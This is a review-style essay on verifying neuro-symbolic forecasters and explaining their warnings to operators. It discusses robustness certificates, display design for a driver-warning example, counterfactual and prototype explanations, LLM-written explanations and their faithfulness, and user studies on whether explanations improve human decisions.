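A symbol can have the right meaning and still flip when the image changes slightly. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, try to prove that this will not upset a rule. In their driving example, one network reports whether there is a red light or a car in front, and another chooses between braking and accelerating. The rule is that the vehicle must brake if there is a red light or a car in front. The probability that the networks' outputs satisfy it is:

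```
P(rule) = brake + accelerate × (1 − red light) × (1 − car in front)
```

An image counts as robust if this probability stays above 0.5 for every change that alters each pixel by at most a limit ε. There are too many such changes to test one by one, so the method starts with a range for each pixel and works out a range for every later quantity, through the networks and then through the formula.

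These ranges are wider than they need to be. Suppose "brake" can lie between 0.4 and 0.9, "accelerate" between 0.1 and 0.6, "red light" is at most 0.4 and "car in front" is at most 0.2. Taking the worst end of each range gives 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.448, which is too low for a proof. But "brake" and "accelerate" always add up to 1, so they cannot both be at their lowest. The true worst case is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.688, so the image is robust. The method can therefore fail to certify a robust image, but it never certifies one that is not robust.

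The approximate method is much faster. An exact tool needed 314 seconds per image even for a small network that reads digits, while the approximate method took about 0.09 seconds per dashcam image, including the time to handle the rule. Tests on sums of digits suggest that approximating the rule only slightly reduces the share of cases that can be certified. With five digits, the method certified 76.7% of cases, compared with 78.3% when a solver handled the rule exactly.

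On the dashcam images, the share that the method could certify fell quickly as the permitted change grew:

| Largest change per pixel (ε) | Images certified |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0.00% |

These changes are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the brightness levels in an ordinary digital image are about 0.004 apart, four times the largest change in the table. The 0% means that the method could prove nothing about changes large enough for a camera to record. Some images might still satisfy the rule under the changes tested, but the ranges may have become too wide to prove it. Manginas and colleagues suggest training networks to be easier to verify.

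EVENFLOW (2026) offers an open-source toolkit for verifying the neural models in complex event forecasting. A verifier only measures resilience, so engineers still have to retrain a model that fails, although the toolkit is described as making models "more resilient to noise".

A certificate also does not verify what the symbols mean. The formula treats "red light" and "car in front" alike, so a network that swapped them would earn the same certificates. A network that always braked would satisfy the rule with a probability of 1 on every image. Neither is a serious worry in this experiment, because Manginas and colleagues trained each network on labels for its own outputs and reached accuracies of 97.2% and 96.3%. Both would be worries for a forecaster trained only on event labels. Marconato and colleagues similarly point out that proving a car always stops for pedestrians is worth little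 if the "pedestrian" symbol does not represent pedestrians.

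## How patterns and forecasts are shown to operators

An operator can catch a wrong symbol, such as "tired" for a blocked road, only if the display also shows the picture that the word labels or a note that the word is unreliable.

### Five questions about a warning

| The operator's question | A display that helps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Why this warning? | The rule in words, with the transitions taken so far | Whether the symbols were right |
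| Why now? | The current state, and the event that last changed it | How likely the missing step is |
| What would cancel it? | A counterfactual, which is a small change that would alter the forecast | Whether anyone can make that change |
| How sure is the system? | Each symbol's probability beside the raw signal | Whether such probabilities have been right before |
| What has the system not seen? | The most similar past cases, and how similar they are | How the forecaster behaves outside them |

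Software can use a template to show the rule and the current state, because both come from the automaton. Counterfactuals take more work, since the software has to rerun the forecaster on altered inputs. Similar cases require an archive of past signals with known outcomes.

### A display for the driver warning

Take the two images from Manginas and colleagues' worked example, and assume again that the next image will give the same outputs as the second. The chance of a violation by the next image is then 47%. A fleet manager's screen could look like this:

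```
VIOLATION BY THE NEXT IMAGE                     47%
  may already have happened, in image 2         26%

RULE      driver tired or road blocked in one image,
          then vehicle fast in the next

READINGS              tired or blocked     fast
  image 1 [picture]        86%              60%
  image 2 [picture]        97%              30%

NOW       probably caution (72%): a fast vehicle in the
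          next image would be a violation

CHECK     vehicle slow in image 2:   47% becomes 29%
          vehicle fast in image 2:   47% becomes 90%

TO END    one image with a slow vehicle, a rested driver
CAUTION   and a clear road (this cannot undo a violation)

SIMILAR   three past sequences with the closest readings
          [pictures and outcomes]

LIMITS    training did not separate "tired" from "blocked"
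          no accuracy figures exist for single symbols
          the 47% assumes a 30% chance of speed next
```

The display merges "tired" and "blocked" because labels for whole sequences cannot distinguish them. A manager who needs to know which one applies must look at the picture.

Showing the transitions that led to the current state is harder than it sounds, because the system doesn't know for certain which ones the automaton took. Multiplying the guard probabilities gives the chance of each history:

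| Image 1 | Image 2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Tired or blocked | Slow, and still tired or blocked | 58% |
| Tired or blocked | Fast, so a violation | 26% |
| Neither | Tired or blocked | 14% |
| Any other history | | 2% |

A display showing only the most likely history would be wrong 42% of the time, even if every probability were accurate. Listing the top two seems a reasonable compromise here, because the second is the one that needs investigating.

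The "check" lines show how much the forecast depends on a reading that the manager can verify by eye:

```
slow in image 2:   0.97 × 0.30                 = 0.29
fast in image 2:   0.86 + 0.14 × 0.97 × 0.30   = 0.90
```

If the vehicle was slow, no violation has happened yet, and the forecast is 29%, the chance of caution (0.97) times the chance of speed in the next image (0.30). If it was fast, there is an 86% chance that the violation is already complete, plus a small chance that one follows. For the first image, the forecast is 29% if the driver was rested and the road clear, and 50% if the driver was tired or the road was not clear. So checking the speed in image 2 can change the forecast much more than checking the driver in image 1, although operators will probably notice the word "tired" first. These figures all assume a 30% chance of speed in the next image, but a vehicle that was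 plainly slow a moment ago is probably less likely than that to be fast next, so the real difference may be larger.

A green light for "familiar situation" would reassure people too often, because Abeywickrama and colleagues' coverage score, which could drive it, was unreliable when operating conditions really changed. Past cases with their pictures at least let the manager judge how closely they resemble the current situation.

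This layout is an illustration. Only a test with fleet managers could show whether they read past the first line and interpret the layout correctly.

### Asking what would change the forecast

Kreuzer, Zdravkovic and Papapetrou (2025), in *PAX-TS*, start from questions that users ask about forecasts of values, such as why productivity at 15:00 looks so low or how to increase the trend. Their method works on any forecaster, because it only changes the input and watches the output. It raises or lowers one past reading by up to 10%, changes neighbouring readings by less so that the curve stays smooth, and runs the forecaster again. For any property of the forecast, such as its maximum, it then calculates:

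```
change ratio = (property of new forecast
                − property of original forecast)
               ÷ size of the change to the input
```

The user can see the result as a plot of which past readings affect the maximum, a grid relating every past reading to every future one, or a graph of which variables influence which. On monthly rainfall, the grid for an accurate forecaster had clear diagonal stripes, meaning that each forecast depended on readings from the same season in earlier years. The grid for a poor forecaster showed that it relied almost entirely on the last reading. Across 60 pairings of forecaster and dataset, error averaged 96% of a naive baseline's for pairings with the last-reading pattern and 42% for those with full diagonals. The grid could therefore help someone choose between forecasters before any warning arrives.

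PAX-TS is less convincing as advice on what to do, because it measures how the forecast changes when someone edits past readings. Kreuzer and colleagues suggest that farmers could use it to tune irrigation to raise minimum soil moisture, but watering a field is different from editing its moisture readings, and the forecaster may never have learned the effect of watering. Kreuzer and colleagues also describe the explanations as comprehensible to humans but don't report a user study.

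A counterfactual explanation shows the smallest change to an input that would give a different result. Methods usually find it by minimising the sum of a penalty for missing the desired result and the distance from the original input. Schlegel and Seidl (2026) review such methods for time series classifiers in *What-If Explanations Over Time* and leave forecasting to future work. A forecast has no class to change, so a designer would first have to choose a target, such as a warning probability below 20%.

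The smallest change is often not the most useful one to show. In one example from the review, a gradient-based method may change the classification of a car sensor signal by shifting the entire curve down slightly, while another method may replace a single oscillation with a piece of a real signal from the other class. The shift may be smaller by the usual distance measures, but an engineer can look for a cause of the oscillation and can do little with a slightly lower curve. In Schlegel and Seidl's own experiments, some methods altered only about 10% of a sequence, while unconstrained optimisation could alter over 70% of the time points by tiny amounts.

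A change also has to be realistic and possible to make. Reducing a spike in a patient's heart rate might change the classification from "at risk" to "normal", but the spike has already happened, so the edited curve explains the classification without recommending an action. According to the review, current methods rarely account for what a particular user can change, few explicitly preserve trends or seasonal patterns, and most research has focused on algorithms rather than how people understand the results.

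Symbols make the search for counterfactuals much easier. Three symbols allow only eight kinds of next image, so the driver display can cover every case. From the caution state, four kinds complete a violation, three prolong the caution, and one ends it. All eight cases concern the future, so the manager can still act. But a counterfactual about symbols is only as reliable as the symbols' grounding.

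### Forecasts built from typical curves

Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *ProtoTS*, explain a forecast by its resemblance to a few typical patterns, called prototypes. Their main test data describe electricity demand, with 22 supporting variables such as temperature and holidays. Each prototype consists of a point in the network's internal space and a curve, such as the demand over a summer day. The network turns the inputs into a point of its own, measures its distance to each prototype, and mixes the curves:

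```
weight of a prototype = exp(−distance) ÷ sum of exp(−distance) over all
forecast = sum of (weight × curve)
```

Suppose the input is at distance 1 from the "summer" prototype and 2 from the "workday" prototype, which gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If their curves are at 90 and 60 at noon, the noon forecast is the weighted average, about 82. In one region, the model had six prototypes and later split each into two finer ones. For example, it split "holidays" into the Spring Festival and all other holidays.

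ProtoTS computes its forecast from the curves and weights, so the explanation is faithful for that step, but it does not show why the network placed a certain day near "summer". People named the prototypes afterwards by looking at when each was active, so the names need the same checks as those of any discovered feature. On the demand data, ProtoTS was also more accurate than the best rival, with a mean absolute error 21% lower.

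An expert could also edit the prototypes. Splitting the Spring Festival pattern again, to separate regular demand from a pattern that strengthens as the holiday goes on, reduced the squared error for those days from 0.099 to 0.090. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the approach suits repeating patterns and needs more prototypes for irregular ones, which is a drawback for warnings about rare events.

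In a test of the explanations, 24 users saw forecasts and explanations from three models in random order. The Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) shows how much weight it gives to different inputs and past moments, and NBEATSx splits a forecast into parts such as trend and season.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Usability score | Average forecast error on the demand data |
|---|---|---|---|
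| ProtoTS | 77% | 73 | 0.106 |
| TFT | 64% | 30 | 0.213 |
| NBEATSx | 62% | 39 | 0.563 |

The usability score comes from a standard questionnaire of ten statements and runs from 0 to 100, but it is not a percentage. A gap of more than 30 points suggests that people found the prototypes far easier to work with.

To answer the questions, users had to infer the inputs, such as which season the forecast day most likely belonged to or whether it was a holiday. This is a narrower task than understanding the model. Several ProtoTS prototypes correspond to seasons and holidays, so the questions suited its explanations. Grid operators already know the season, but they need to know whether to believe the evening peak and what would lower it, which the questions did not test.

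The table also shows much larger errors for NBEATSx, and a badly forecast summer day may not look like summer, whatever explanation accompanies it. Peng and colleagues report no comparison group that saw only the forecast curves, which would have shown how much the explanations added.

### Choosing examples that show how a forecaster behaves

*INSIGHTS* (Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues, 2026) aims to show how a forecaster generally behaves, before operators consider any particular warning. The software selects a few episodes and shows the predictions next to what happened. It scores every episode for importance, using criteria such as how steep the trend is, how far the values leave the normal range, or how suddenly the direction changes. It then repeatedly takes a few top-scoring candidates and adds the one that differs most from the episodes already chosen. This comparison allows for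 shifts in timing, so two similar surges an hour apart count as alike.

The choice of which episodes to show matters because most are uneventful. On artificial data with four types of event, six episodes chosen by INSIGHTS included all four types. Six chosen by ProtoDash, an existing method for selecting representative examples, included three types, and six chosen at random included one type.

The user study had 103 participants, mostly science and engineering students. Each saw six examples, chosen by either INSIGHTS or ProtoDash, of a model that predicts stock prices. In four questions, they then tried to pick the model's prediction from three candidates. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this test, called forward simulation, and it measures understanding much better than asking for the season does.

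Participants in the INSIGHTS group were right 77% of the time and those in the ProtoDash group 68%; guessing would give 33%. A difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the methods were equally good (p = 0.08), so the abstract's claim that INSIGHTS gave participants an enhanced understanding is stronger than the evidence. The result shows that people can learn how a forecaster behaves from six examples, but this forecaster was very simple and repeated the previous price with some noise added.

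Interviews with three intensive care clinicians about a heart-rate predictor give a better idea of what examples can do for an expert. One clinician noticed that the predictor favoured the last three readings, which matched a setting in the model. Only the INSIGHTS examples prompted comments about oscillations. However, the clinicians called the model good and trustworthy after every selection, including the random one, from which they learned almost nothing. They also found individual predictions hard to understand without details such as which inputs mattered.

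For the driver forecaster, the selection should include correct warnings, false alarms and missed violations. A manager who has seen three false alarms caused by low sun would know to check for low sun at the next warning.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn a table of numbers into a fluent paragraph, which operators may well prefer to the table. This is risky because the paragraph reads equally well whether or not it describes what the forecaster did.

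Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *From XAI to Stories*, generated 660 explanations of weekly forecasts of one French household's electricity use. They varied the forecaster, the language model and the instructions. They also varied whether the language model received attributions, which are scores for how much each input pushed the forecast up or down, from two common methods called SHAP and LIME. Two language models then graded the explanations from 1 to 5. These are the averages for the three machine-learning forecasters:

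| Attributions supplied | Accuracy | Relevance to lay readers | Relevance to experts | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.57 | 4.31 | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| SHAP | 4.53 | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.30 |
| None | 4.49 | 4.31 | 3.78 | 4.38 |

The grades barely changed when the language model was given no attributions. It still had the forecast, the input values and the forecaster's usual accuracy, but no information about how the forecaster had used the inputs. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that attributions add only a little, and only for experts. A more worrying reading is that the graders could not tell an account of the forecaster's calculation from a plausible story about household electricity. In the grading, "accuracy" meant agreement with the values the language model was given, so a text written without attributions could not misreport them.

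The choice of language model affected the grades most, with averages ranging from 3.90 for Llama-3-8B to 4.66 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the two graders, which may have raised its score. All three models are old by late 2026, and newer ones would surely write better, but they still could not supply information about the forecaster that they were not given. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people make better decisions with the higher-rated texts.

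A direct test of faithfulness would compare the written explanation with the forecast. *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (Ashok, Williams and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, using a language model as the forecaster. Each of 71 types of task combined past data with a written note that a good forecast had to take into account. In one task, for example, the note was that past zeros came from maintenance and gave no information about the normal level. The model had to explain how the note should affect the forecast before producing the numbers.

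Ashok and colleagues wrote a reference answer for each task, and five people checked the answers. Three language models judged whether the explanations matched the references, and their judgments matched those of human judges more than 90% of the time on a sample. A forecast passed if the note at least halved the error in the part of the forecast it concerned.

The best models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, gave a correct explanation and a passing forecast in 75% of tasks. Models of every size sometimes explained the effect correctly but failed to apply it, which Ashok and colleagues call the "Execution Gap". Without a note, the leading models forecast about as well as a specialised forecaster, so weakness with numbers is unlikely to fully explain the gap. No model gave a passing forecast with a wrong explanation.

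The gap depends partly on the choice of a 50% threshold, although the pattern held for thresholds from 30% to 80%. Oddly, Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on this test than some much smaller models, even though it had the lowest average error of all the models when it forecast from the notes without explaining first. Still, the experiment shows that a model can correctly explain what a forecast should reflect while producing numbers that don't reflect it. A separate language model that describes someone else's forecaster is even less connected to the calculation.

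The experiment also graded explanations against the factors the forecast should depend on, not those the model actually used. Designers can easily run the stricter test on a symbolic forecaster by changing one symbol in the record, asking for a new explanation, and checking whether the text changes as the automaton implies. If a tired driver goes fast only in the first image, the text must not report a violation. If "fast" in the first image drops from 60% to zero, the reasons given should stay the same, because speed has no effect in the starting state.

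With an automaton, designers can avoid most of the problem by filling in a template, as in the driver display. If they want smoother prose, software can check every symbol, number and state in the text against the record before anyone reads it. Descriptions written by people need the same check. Boura and Katzouris, for example, described their own overtaking rule loosely.

### EVENFLOW's interpreter and the law

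AIoDP's *EVENFLOW tools designed to support your work* (2025) describes EVENFLOW's Reasoning-Based Forecast Interpreter as a software component for adding rules to AI models, which should improve their predictions and let users trace the logic behind them. The listed benefits include analysing wrong predictions and retraining models more effectively. The code is open source, which suits the data scientists among its intended users better than someone who has to act on a warning. The description contains no screenshot, sample explanation or test with users, so it doesn't show what an operator would see. CORDIS does list a final evaluation, with feedback from the project's three use cases, among the planned deliverables.

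An earlier notice, AIoDP's *EVENFLOW innovations recognised by European Commission's Innovation Radar* (2025), adds that the neural and symbolic parts will keep changing together as new data arrive. This may help accuracy, but operators could lose the benefit of practice whenever the symbols change, as Oprea's participants did when the letters changed. The display should at least show when the rule or its symbols last changed and what they were before.

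Compliance officers are also among the tool's intended users, presumably because of laws such as the EU's AI Act of 2024. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limitations, stay alert to the risk of over-reliance, interpret their output correctly, and override or stop them. Article 13 requires instructions that cover matters such as accuracy and foreseeable risks. Neither article requires a readable rule, and the "limits" lines of the driver display would probably do more to meet these requirements than the rule would. Under the 2024 text, these duties apply from 2 August 2026 to listed high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date, to December 2027 at the latest, so anyone who has to comply should check the current amended text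 for the date.

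## Whether explanations improve human decisions

Researchers who test explanations on people may measure whether people like an explanation, follow the forecast more often because of it, follow the forecast only when it is right, or make better decisions. The first two outcomes are easy to measure, but neither implies the last two. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, for example, five clinicians rated the explanations of a forecast on seven questions, with average scores from 3.60 to 4.60. The paper cautions against treating these ratings as evidence of clinical benefit. Good comprehension scores, such as those users achieved with ProtoTS and INSIGHTS, don't show that people make better decisions either.

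### How trust can rise while decisions get worse

Suppose a fleet manager receives 100 warnings, of which 60 are right and 40 are false alarms. The manager either stops the vehicle or ignores the warning. These invented figures compare three displays:

| Display | Real warnings followed (of 60) | False alarms followed (of 40) | Total followed | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number only | 48 | 12 | 60 | 76 |
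| Persuasive explanation | 54 | 24 | 78 | 70 |
| Explanation that helps spot false alarms | 54 | 8 | 62 | 86 |

With the persuasive explanation, the manager follows 18 more warnings and would probably report more trust in the system. Six of the extra stops prevent violations, but the other 12 are needless, so the manager makes six more mistakes overall.

Whether the decisions are worse depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a missed violation does more than twice as much harm as a needless stop, the manager decides better with the persuasive explanation than with the number alone. If it does more than about 2.7 times as much harm, the manager would do better still to obey every warning and ignore the explanation. Studies therefore need to report missed events and false alarms separately.

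Studies also need to include false alarms. If a study showed the manager only the 60 real warnings, the persuasive explanation would raise the number of right decisions from 48 to 54, but the study would not measure the harm the explanation does when a warning is false.

### Rules compared with feature importance

In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) report the closest test of readable rules for a neural forecaster. Their neural network uses 55 kinds of patient data to predict death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, the same outcomes as the later version of eCART. They showed 39 hospital nurses and physicians five synthetic patients, and explained each prediction with attributions, a counterfactual and a rule. The counterfactual showed altered readings that would take the patient out of the top 5% for risk. The rule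 listed conditions that were enough to keep the patient in that group, such as a heart rate above 92 and a breathing rate above 20 at a certain hour.

The clinicians rated, from −2 to +2, how much they agreed with statements about each explanation. They also ranked the five readings that mattered most for the patient's risk and could revise the ranking after each explanation.

| Explanation | Increased trust in the model | Increased understanding of the model | Was understandable | Average changes to the ranking |
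|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Counterfactual | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Rule | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Brown and colleagues recommend attributions as the main type of explanation, but attributions scored only about a fifth of a point higher than rules on a four-point range. The attribution display also included every reading that appeared in the other two explanations, so it may have given clinicians more information. When the clinicians rated each type in general at the end, they found rules almost as understandable as attributions (0.82 against 0.85), and 32 of 38 preferred short rules with only the few most important conditions.

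The study can't show whether any of the explanations improved decisions. The model had flagged all five patients, and an expert had confirmed that they looked high-risk, so the clinicians never had to recognise a false alarm. The clinicians also didn't choose a treatment.

These rules also differ from the patterns that a neurosymbolic forecaster uses. Separate software produced them after the network had made its prediction, and their conditions refer to recorded measurements, not to a network's symbols. The lower ratings are therefore weak evidence against patterns that compute the forecast, but they do count against the assumption that clinicians will prefer an explanation just because it is a rule.

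*Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports that heart specialists and their colleagues gave similar answers about a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure. They liked attributions best but wanted all three types of explanation in layers, with attributions for a quick first look, rules as brief cues, and counterfactuals for difficult cases.

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026), 14 Australian intensive care doctors and nurses discussed alerts that warn of a patient's decline up to eight hours ahead. The alerts were all correct, but the explanations varied in quality. For one patient, the main factor in one explanation matched the vital sign that had set off the alarm, while the other explanation left that sign out. Most participants didn't mind the disagreement as long as the alert was right. One senior nurse would take an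 alert seriously even with a poor explanation, and then work out what was wrong with the patient.

That attitude is sensible when an alert only prompts someone to look at a patient. But clinicians don't know beforehand which alerts are right, and the study didn't test whether a poor explanation would help them recognise a wrong one. Participants also expected explanations to matter most to junior staff and people new to the tool, who are probably also the least able to tell when an explanation is wrong.

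The wording of an explanation can also influence clinicians. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about six written cases with advice from a computer system. They accepted the advice more readily when it came with an explanation in clinical terms than when it came alone or with SHAP attributions. Greater acceptance is good only if the advice is right, so this result is evidence of the second outcome, following the forecast more often.

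### Adjusting a sales forecast

Companies often let staff adjust a computer's sales forecast by hand, which gives researchers a decision they can score. In *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, Feddersen (2024) gave each of 230 online workers forecasts for three food products, based on real Walmart data. Most worked in management or sales or were students aiming for such a role. They could change any of the 14 daily values before approving each forecast.

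One group saw only the forecast, a second also saw the components the model had combined to calculate it, and a third could also adjust those components. For Memorial Day in 2016, for instance, the model started from a general level of 72 units, subtracted 28.4 for the time of year and 16.5 because it was a Monday, and added 43.1 for the holiday, which gave about 70.

The table gives the size of the adjustments relative to the changes that would have made the forecasts perfect. An error of 1 means the final forecast was as accurate as the model's.

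| Display | Forecasts adjusted | Size of adjustments | Average error | Standard deviation of error | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 86% | 0.38 | 1.07 | 0.36 | 5.13 |
| Components shown | 78% | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.22 | 4.74 |
| Components adjustable | 62% | 0.32 | 1.08 | 0.44 | 4.31 |

On average, people made the forecasts slightly worse in all three groups, and the differences in error between groups were not significant. Seeing the calculation reduced the size of people's adjustments by about a third and made their errors less variable. However, the people who received no explanation were the most satisfied and felt they understood the model best.

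The explanation in this experiment was the model's actual calculation, so the experiment is more relevant to automata than most tests of attributions. It suggests that a faithful explanation can discourage pointless changes, and that letting untrained operators edit a model's components is risky. The people who adjusted components made some of the largest changes, because redrawing one line could shift the forecasts for many days at once.

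Feddersen acknowledges that the experiment put human judgment at a disadvantage. Participants could earn a bonus by improving the model's forecasts, but they knew nothing about the products that the model didn't, whereas a real planner may know about a promotion or a supply shortage. Feddersen had planned to include a recent change in weekday sales that the model had missed, but dropped it after about half of the ten people in a trial run found the task confusing. Participants did improve the forecast for one product, where the model's values were visibly too low. The groups may also have differed from the start, because the version without explanations took less time for the same pay and may have attracted more experienced workers.

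A more accurate judgment doesn't always lead to a different decision. For example, a manager who believes a warning may have no spare driver to send. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues randomly varied the predictions shown with written patient cases. Predictions of the risk of death improved clinicians' own prognoses but didn't change their key decisions about palliative care and advance care planning. The experiment didn't test explanations, but it shows that they may not change decisions even if they improve judgment.

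In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, eight clinicians chose insulin doses for forty patients with no AI, with a recommended dose, and with a recommended dose and its explanation. Their accuracy improved slightly but not significantly. With eight clinicians, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

### When the forecast or its explanation is wrong

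Researchers learn much more about an explanation when the AI's advice is wrong than when it is correct. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on diagnosing skin disease from images. Some saw only the AI's diagnosis, while others also saw similar images or an explanation written by a language model. Diagnosis concerns a present condition, so the study is only indirect evidence about forecasts.

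DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that when the AI was right, written explanations raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4%, more than the diagnosis alone did. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with written explanations and by 14.6% with the diagnosis alone. The explanations mostly made people follow the AI more, as the persuasive explanation did in the fleet example. They also often raised people's confidence in wrong answers.

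Physicians' diagnoses improved by 17.7% when they were given a suggested diagnosis with a written explanation and by 25.8% when they were given the suggestion alone, although this difference wasn't statistically significant. The explanations brought physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, which could matter if, for example, it prompts an unsure doctor to order another test.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that medical training protected the physicians from most of the persuasive effect. Fleet managers and plant engineers may have less protection, even if they are experts in their own work. A physician can check an explanation against a skin image, which shows the disease itself, but managers and engineers have no way to observe a violation that hasn't happened yet.

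Lay people in the skin study found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic, as MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports. "Signs of fatigue" could therefore persuade a manager more than "eyes closed in image 1", although only the second is easy to check. People also relied on the AI more if they saw its explanation before forming their own view. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* mentions making users commit to an initial answer first as a possible remedy. That is practical for a diagnosis, but perhaps not for a warning that leaves only a few seconds to act.

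*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. A deliberately biased AI that came with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help them recognise the bias. The drop includes the harm done by the biased advice itself, so it shows that the explanations failed to protect the clinicians, but not that they caused the drop. The paper argues from such evidence that developers should focus on verifying AI systems rather than explaining them.

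People also have trouble judging the quality of other people's reasons. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) used language models to score the reasoning that human forecasters wrote in forecasting tournaments. The scores were more reliable for identifying inaccurate forecasters than for identifying the most accurate ones. A comparison with human ratings suggested that the qualities that make an explanation look good do not always go with accuracy. Reading someone's reasons may therefore help to screen out bad forecasts, but it is a poor way to find the best ones.

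### Outcome feedback

Earlier research had cast doubt on whether explanations help people and AI systems make better decisions together. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found in 2021 that people could more easily predict the output of a simple model whose workings they could see, but were worse at noticing its large mistakes. The same year, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. Buçinca and colleagues warned that ratings and simplified tasks can mislead researchers about how well people will decide. They also showed that making people think before accepting advice can reduce overreliance.

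In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 74 studies of people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations didn't change this.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the same 74 studies and reached a more hopeful reading. They looked at whether participants found out the correct answer after each case, which happened in only ten of the studies. In the table, the effect is the performance of the person with AI minus that of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, in standard deviations.

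| Studies with explanations | Number of results | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback on outcomes | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Feedback on outcomes | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly if people can learn from outcomes when to rely on the AI. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The interval for the positive effect includes zero, and none of the studies randomly varied feedback, so those with feedback may have differed in other ways.

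The description of the older experiments may matter more than the estimate. The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases. Its participants were like operators on their first morning with a new system, so its results could be too pessimistic about operators who have used the system for a year.

*Comparables XAI* (2026) shows how people can learn from outcomes. Participants estimated quantities such as house prices with the help of an AI, and could see its estimates for similar houses next to the real prices. One participant noticed that the AI's estimates were too low for all the similar houses, and so went above its estimate for the new one. Another participant mostly followed the figure on the screen. The driver display's three similar past sequences could support the same kind of correction if it also showed what the forecaster had predicted for them.

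Feedback is harder to get when the forecast event can be prevented. If the manager stops the vehicle, no violation occurs, and nobody finds out whether the warning was right. If violations are rare, even a manager who ignores every warning will see few violations. Designers could let managers practise on archived sequences with known outcomes, although Berger and colleagues' analysis doesn't test this.

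### EVENFLOW's evaluation and the nearest evidence

None of these experiments tested patterns built from a neural network's symbols on the operators who would use them. EVENFLOW was in a good position to run such a test, and its plans included an interim and a final evaluation. CORDIS describes the final one in a single sentence, which doesn't identify who judged the tools, how they judged them, or whether anyone used a forecast to make a decision.

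The use cases also limited what an evaluation could measure. In the factory, the forecasts were meant to run on the robots and help them avoid trouble, so there may have been no human decision to improve. For cancer, according to an AIODP page, forecasts would "empower doctors to make informed decisions" and significantly improve patients' chances. Doctors can make decisions about invented cases, as they did for Parikh and colleagues, so virtual patients could have been used to test whether the forecasts helped doctors decide, but not whether they improved real patients' chances.

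For now, we can only infer how such patterns affect operators from other kinds of explanation. A short rule would probably increase operators' trust in a forecaster, since all three types of explanation increased trust among Brown and colleagues' clinicians. Feddersen's results suggest that seeing the real calculation might also discourage operators from overriding good forecasts for no reason. The skin study is a reason to worry about wrong symbols. If the network outputs "tired" when the road is blocked, the rule presents that mistake as a clear and believable reason.

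A direct test would give operators the same forecasts in three forms: the number alone, the number with the pattern, and the number with the pattern and the original images. It would include correct warnings, false alarms, and correct warnings in which the network got the symbols wrong. The last group would show whether operators who rightly stop the vehicle then choose the wrong remedy.

### Reasons to explain that do not depend on accuracy

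Explanations can be worth having even if they never improve an operator's decisions, because they can expose faults in a model. The classic example is a readable model's rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, says explanations let clinicians detect implausible behaviour in a model and discuss individual cases with colleagues, but warns that explanations added after a model is built can be unstable.

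One engineer who finds such a fault can fix it for every later user. An experiment that compares operators with and without explanations wouldn't measure this benefit, because both groups would use the corrected model.

To contest a decision, people also need to know the reasons for it. A driver suspended because of a 47% risk has nothing specific to dispute. If the record shows that the system classified the driver as tired in image 1, the driver can point out that the image shows a rested driver and a blocked road. EU data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. But a manager usually makes the final decision in a system like this one, which can weaken the driver's claim to an explanation under that law.

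Operators may also want to contest the forecast. In the studies that *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* reviews, health professionals wanted to override recommendations they considered wrong. Some feared that regulators would use the systems to standardise care even where a clinician disagreed, and others feared that novices would follow the recommendations automatically. Participants in two studies cared only about the model's output, not how it worked.

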